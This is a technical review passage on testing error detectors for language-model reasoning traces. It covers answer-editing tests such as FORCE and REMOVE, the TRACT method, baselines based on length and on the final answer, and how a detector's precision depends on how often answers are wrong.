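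When a test set is small, the size of the rarer group matters most. Hard2Verify has 200 solutions, but Pandit and colleagues found that only 4 of the 72 from Claude Sonnet 4 were entirely correct, so a false-alarm rate for that model's solutions would be based on four examples. Small samples favour a paper's winning method if the researchers tried many and reported the best, but they don't consistently favour short answers or traces. The conflicting scores for existing detectors on TruthfulQA show how widely such results can vary.

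The test questions may also have been in a model's training data. A verifier that has memorized an answer can reject a wrong solution without checking the reasoning, which would inflate its score on older benchmarks. Pandit and colleagues reduced this risk by using competition problems from 2024 onwards. Also, 78.5% of their samples are open-ended, so there is usually no short answer to memorize. However, those problems could now be in the training data of newer models. The best protection is to use problems published after the model's training data ends.

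Finally, most of the traces come from small open models. Researchers need access to activations to train a probe, and ProcessBench took its solutions from open Qwen and Llama models. This probably inflates verifiers' scores. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B did far worse on frontier models' solutions in Hard2Verify than on ProcessBench, but Hard2Verify's problems are also harder and newer, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the models. The effect on probes' scores is less clear. One probe in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's study averaged 0.88 on HaluBench across twelve models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. This suggests that probes can work at many model sizes, but HaluBench doesn't test long traces.

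### How much of the gap remains

Cheng and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they labelled the same answers in two ways. AUROC fell in 67% of settings when they labelled answers by matching text, but in 54% when they compared meanings. Even if the settings were independent, 54% would be only about 1.5 standard deviations above what chance would give. Better labels therefore remove most of the evidence that reasoning weakens detectors in general.

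Labeling errors from ROUGE or a judge can't explain the losses on multiple-choice questions, because grading those answers only requires checking a letter, though harder errors could still account for part of the losses. Verifiers also had trouble locating faulty steps on benchmarks with natural errors and human labels, so artificial errors and automatic labels don't fully explain that difficulty.

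Semantic entropy scored much lower on traces than on short answers. Language models labelled the answers in both cases, so ROUGE can't be the reason, but the differences in models and questions might explain the gap.

Santilli and colleagues, Ilia and Aziz, and *The Illusion of Progress* all studied label bias using short answers. No one has yet measured how far mistakes in step labels favour particular detectors. To find out, researchers would need to run the same detectors on the same questions with and without reasoning, and have people label both the answers and the steps. They would also need traces from frontier models, whose activations are usually available only to the companies that built them.

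## Testing whether a detector reads the reasoning

A detector can do well on reasoning traces without using the reasoning, for example by checking whether ten samples end in the same answer. Zollicoffer and colleagues test for this by editing the answer and leaving the steps unchanged. If a detector's signal comes from the steps, its accuracy should hardly change.

The test uses two edits. FORCE inserts the correct answer into every trace in a standard format. REMOVE deletes the lines that state the answer, such as those that begin "Final Answer:". Each trace keeps its original label, so one that ended in a wrong answer still counts as wrong after the edit.

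Suppose a model works through the pencil problem but never corrects 36 × 2 = 62. Its last two lines are "422 − 150 = 272 pencils are left" and "Final Answer: 272". FORCE changes the last line to "Final Answer: 282", and REMOVE deletes it. The faulty multiplication stays in both versions.

### What happened to existing detectors

The researchers tested five models, including gpt-oss-120b and Amazon's Nova Pro, on four benchmarks: BBH-Tracking (working out who holds an object after a series of swaps), GPQA Diamond (hard science questions), MATH-500 (competition maths) and CausalT5K (judging whether causal claims are valid). Each model wrote ten traces per question, of up to 2,048 tokens each.

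The table gives average AUROCs over the 20 model-benchmark pairs, calculated from the published results. AUROCs in this section are percentages, so 50 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | FORCE | REMOVE |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-match repetition (how often samples give the same answer) | 50.0 | 51.1 |
| Semantic entropy, normalised | 50.0 | 53.6 |
| Absence of contradiction between samples | 54.6 | 54.8 |
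| BERTScore (word-by-word similarity of meaning) | 57.2 | 56.3 |
| Cosine similarity of embeddings | 56.7 | 56.9 |
| Semantic embedding uncertainty | 52.6 | 57.4 |
| RACE | 53.1 | 59.7 |
| TRACT (the researchers' own method) | 67.2 | 68.0 |

The averages hide large variation. With Gemma-3-27B, RACE scored 76.17 under FORCE and 54.67 under REMOVE on BBH-Tracking, but 24.28 under FORCE and 59.01 under REMOVE on GPQA Diamond. A score of 24.28 means that RACE usually rated the originally wrong traces as less suspicious than the right ones.

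In another test, the researchers revealed each trace one step at a time and recorded how much each detector's score changed. The scores from RACE and exact-match repetition changed most when the final answer appeared. Most of the other detectors' scores changed during the early steps and then levelled off.

The published table covers only the edited traces, and the comparison with unedited traces appears as a scatter plot, so it is hard to tell how much of each detector's error comes from the edits and how much was already present without them.

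### Scores that were certain in advance

Exact-match repetition and semantic entropy scored exactly 50.00 under FORCE in all 20 pairings. This was inevitable because FORCE gives all ten samples the same answer, so both detectors give every question the same score.

Despite this result, someone who only wants to know whether the answer is wrong can reasonably use agreement between answers. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, the entropy of eight sampled answers had an average AUROC of 83 to 88 across five benchmarks, depending on the model. FORCE would cut that to 50, which wouldn't reveal a fault in the detector but would mean that its score can't be described as a measure of reasoning quality.

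RACE's results are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues designed it to judge whether the main answer is wrong, but no answer is wrong after FORCE. RACE also uses the final answer to decide which steps to keep in its summary of the trace, so changing the answer can change the steps it compares.

FORCE adds information as well as removing it. In the pencil example, the working ends at 272 but the last line now gives 282. Only wrong traces contain this contradiction, so a detector could score close to 100 under FORCE just by comparing the last two lines. That might explain RACE's 76.17 on BBH-Tracking but can't explain the 24.28 on GPQA Diamond.

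REMOVE has the opposite weakness, since the answer often remains in the reasoning. For example, deleting "Final Answer: 272" still leaves "272 pencils are left". This may be why semantic entropy reached 77 and 80 on MATH-500 for two of the models under REMOVE. On GPQA Diamond, it stayed within about half a point of 50, as it would if nearly every trace formed its own cluster.

### TRACT

TRACT uses only the text of the ten traces. It discards the lines that announce the answer and then calculates eleven features in three groups:

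- Structure: whether hedging words such as "maybe" become more common as the trace goes on, whether step lengths become more irregular, and how many steps the longest of the ten traces has. Colons and a long single step lower the suspicion score.
- Coherence: how many question marks and words there are per step, and how often a step is no longer than the one before.
- Content: how few words the traces share at their middle and last steps, and how often neighbouring steps repeat a name.

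To compare two steps, TRACT divides the number of distinct words they share by the total number of distinct words across both. "That leaves 282" and "That leaves 272" share two of their four distinct words, so the overlap is 0.5.

TRACT rescales the features and adds them up with fixed weights, so it needs no training. It gives less weight to the coherence and content features as the average step length approaches 28 words, because a question in a long explanatory paragraph may not be a sign of confusion. These two groups keep 63% of their weight at 18 words and none at 28.

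TRACT had the highest AUROC of the eight detectors in 17 of the 20 pairings under FORCE and in 14 under REMOVE. Its AUROC averaged 69.6 on unedited traces. It did badly with Nova Pro, where its AUROC on BBH-Tracking was 44.59.

TRACT is stable partly by design. It drops the answer lines before scoring, so REMOVE should change nothing, and on BBH-Tracking and CausalT5K the scores were identical to two decimal places. On MATH-500, however, TRACT's score fell from 81.3 to 69.7 for gpt-oss-120b and from 76.4 to 62.7 for Nemotron-30B. Its filter presumably misses some lines that REMOVE catches, so part of TRACT's original signal on maths probably came from the answer too. The content group alone scored 80.3 on MATH-500, slightly more than the full method's 78.9, and agreement between the last words of maths solutions is close to agreement between answers.

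TRACT also doesn't check any inferences. For example, "36 × 2 = 62" and "36 × 2 = 72" have the same length and the same lack of hedging. If all ten traces make this mistake, they share the same wrong numbers, which count as evidence of correctness under TRACT. It also gives one score per question, so it can't distinguish sound from faulty attempts at the same problem. Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge that TRACT doesn't prove correctness and that passing both edits doesn't show that a detector verifies steps.

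Hedging is a weak signal in other studies. Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025), in *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, measured the share of hedged sentences in traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.24 and −0.14 on Omni-MATH, and weaker on a harder benchmark. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found no hedge in 75.3% of models' wrong answers. A count of hedges may also be a proxy for length. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, such a count had an AUROC of 80.7 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, but only 47.4 after controlling for length. TRACT uses the trend in hedging, which should depend less on length. But it also includes the number of steps, and the researchers didn't compare it with a length-only score.

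*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* provides independent evidence that the way a trace unfolds carries some information about whether its answer is correct. Changes in token uncertainty over the trace predicted correctness with an AUROC of up to 80.7.

Combining TRACT with another detector helped more than any of its own features. With the best partner, its average AUROC rose by 5 to 20 points, depending on the model. Those gains are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best partner for each benchmark after seeing the results. With exact-match repetition as the partner on every benchmark, the average still rose from 69.6 to 79.1. The combined versions learned their weights from labelled answers, which TRACT alone doesn't use, and some of the gain must come from the partner. Even so, the detector that did no better than guessing under FORCE was one of the most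 useful additions.

### Damaging the steps instead

The reverse test keeps the answer unchanged and damages the reasoning. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, had three models write ten solutions to each question and picked the one with the highest confidence, based on token probabilities. They then recalculated the confidence after disrupting the links between steps, for example by shuffling the steps. If confidence reflected the logic, it should have become less reliable for picking the right solution.

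Shuffling lowered the accuracy of the selected solutions by only about half a point on average across five benchmarks. Stopping the model from looking back at earlier steps lowered it by about 1.5 points according to the published table, although the paper's introduction gives an average loss of under 1%. Individual results varied much more, and shuffling lowered accuracy by nearly 8 points for Qwen3-8B on GPQA Diamond.

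This is good evidence that confidence doesn't depend much on the order of the steps, but selection accuracy is an insensitive measure because it can change only on questions where some of the ten solutions are right and others are wrong. Qwen3-8B's selected solutions were right on 95.6% of MATH-500, which left little room for any score to do better or worse.

Reward models score solutions during training. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found that altering numbers or disrupting the reasoning changed these scores considerably, but deleting the problem statement made little difference. If a model gives a solution almost the same score without the problem statement, it can't be checking whether the solution answers the problem.

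A third kind of edit adds harmless text. *EST-PRM* (2026) inserted restatements into solutions and made other edits that also left the answer's correctness unchanged. It found that process reward models failed in different ways. *U-Space* lengthened traces without adding information that should affect the model's certainty. Some scores rose and others fell because of how they combined tokens, while a score based on a single answer token barely changed.

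Anyone adapting a detector to traces can combine these edits with ordinary accuracy tests in the six steps below.

### Step 1: fix the target

A test first has to specify whether the detector should catch wrong answers or invalid reasoning, because a correct answer can follow an invalid trace. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on maths problems paired with traces that belonged to other problems. The models answered 82% of similar test problems correctly, although none of their traces was valid. A perfect detector of wrong answers would flag 18% of those outputs, and a perfect detector of invalid traces would flag them all.

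How good a detector looks depends on whether it is scored on labelling every step or on finding the first error. In *AgentProcessBench*, the strongest judge labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 65.8% of records.

### Step 2: compare with length and with the answer alone

Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, tested a baseline that uses only trace length on six reasoning models and ten datasets. Its average AUROC was within 2 or 3 points of the AUROC for the models' stated confidence. They recommend it as a standard baseline because trace length takes no extra work to collect.

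The baseline has to come from the same model and questions as the detector's score, because how well length predicts errors varies with both. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, length had an AUROC of 76 to 97 on open-ended maths but only 52 to 80 on multiple-choice questions. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found that length did not predict correctness on Humanity's Last Exam, where the models got about 9% of questions right. According to *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), an unusually long trace was a sign of failure for DeepSeek-R1, but Qwen3-30B-Thinking still got 84.4% right on the longest tenth of its traces, only a few points below its best.

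Researchers can build the answer-only baseline by deleting the trace and running the same detector on the question and final answer. For sampling methods, the baseline can be the share of samples that agree on the final answer. If the full detector does no better than the baseline, the trace has added nothing, as with some of the probes in *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping*.

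Language-model judges may depend less on the answer. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) had judges assess reasoning steps with and without seeing the correct answer, and almost none of the differences were significant.

### Step 3: run both edits

The detector should score each trace unedited, after FORCE and after REMOVE. Before trusting the REMOVE result, the researcher should search the remaining text for the answer and delete or mask any copies.

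A large drop under both edits suggests that the detector relied on the answer. A stable score is more ambiguous, because neither edit changes the number of steps much, so a detector that measures only length would also pass. The baselines therefore matter here, and it is worth adding an edit that breaks the reasoning. For the pencil problem, the researcher could take a sound trace, change one product to 62, carry the error through the later steps and keep 282 as the final answer. A detector of faulty reasoning should rate the edited trace as more likely to be faulty.

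### Step 4: report results by length and error position

A single AUROC can hide the fact that a detector works on traces of 10 steps but fails on traces of 200. As in the earlier studies of AI agents, judges in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) had more trouble locating errors in longer runs. Annotators found 381 errors in a sample of 50 failed runs, or 7.6 per run, but only one error in each run was critical. Longer runs contained more noncritical errors, which gave the judges more wrong steps to choose from.

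In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, errors early in the reasoning reached the final answer 33.5% of the time and late ones 22.5%, though task difficulty explained much of the difference. If labels are based on the final answer, a detector that is good at catching late errors will therefore seem to raise more false alarms than one that is better at catching early errors.

Tests of how well a detector locates errors also need a baseline that ignores the text, like the fixed-position rule that Subhnil and colleagues used. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), which covers AI agents doing scientific work, always picking the first step correctly located 68.1% of first errors, compared with about 7% for random guessing. The high rate was partly a result of how the test system was built.

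### Step 5: test on an unseen domain

Data from the test domain should not be used to train the detector, choose its settings or decide whether a high or low score means "wrong". Performance often falls sharply under this condition. The neuron-based classifiers in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* averaged an AUROC of 78.3 within a field of knowledge and 56.3 across fields. *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026) describes the same weakness in trained detectors generally.

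Testing a detector on one unseen dataset isn't enough. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) trained a step-level detector on all but one of its datasets and tested it on the one left out. The AUROC ranged from 59.2 to 91.3, depending on which dataset was left out.

When a detector is applied to a different model, its calibration can suffer more than its ranking, as with Zhang and colleagues' probes, so the old threshold may fail. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, detectors fitted to one family of models usually ranked another family's answers well. But a detector fitted to Gemma-3 had a calibration error of 34.3 points on Olmo-3, compared with 9.7 for one fitted to Olmo-3.

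### Step 6: set the threshold at the real error rate

A threshold fixes two rates: recall, the share of wrong answers that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate, the share of right answers that it flags. As the peer reviews in *HalluPeer* showed, precision also depends on how many items are wrong:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of wrong answers, r is recall and f is the false-alarm rate.

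Suppose a detector has 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate. The table shows what it would do with 1,000 answers.

| | 30% of answers wrong | 5% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 300 | 50 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 240 | 40 |
| Right answers flagged | 70 | 95 |
| Precision | 240/310 = 77% | 40/135 = 30% |

With the same recall, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 1.2% to get back to 77% precision at the lower error rate.

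Reasoning alone can cause this kind of drop, because it makes models wrong less often. On MATH-500, the reasoning models in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* got about 4% to 5% of answers wrong, while the other models got 10% to 16% wrong. At a 13% error rate, the detector in the table would have a precision of 54%. If a team switched to a reasoning model, a smaller share of the detector's flags would be correct, even if its AUROC stayed the same.

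The problem is severe at lower error rates. *HALLMARK* calculated that if 2% of citations were false, only 4% of GPT-5.1's flags would be correct. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) argues that recall and the false-alarm rate carry over from one collection of items to another, while precision doesn't. With reasoning traces, even those two rates may not carry over, because harder questions or longer traces can change both.

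The researcher needs labelled traces from the setting where the detector will run. If 5% of answers are wrong, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 50 errors, enough to measure a recall of 80% to within about 11 percentage points. Adding more known errors narrows the uncertainty in recall, but the researcher still has to calculate precision using the real error rate.

The best threshold also depends on what happens to flagged answers. If missing an error is ten times as bad as having to check an answer, it is worth checking any group of answers in which more than one in ten is wrong. By that standard, 30% precision is acceptable. A person would check 135 answers instead of 1,000 and find 40 of the 50 errors. If the system withheld every flagged answer instead, users would lose 95 right answers to avoid 40 wrong ones.
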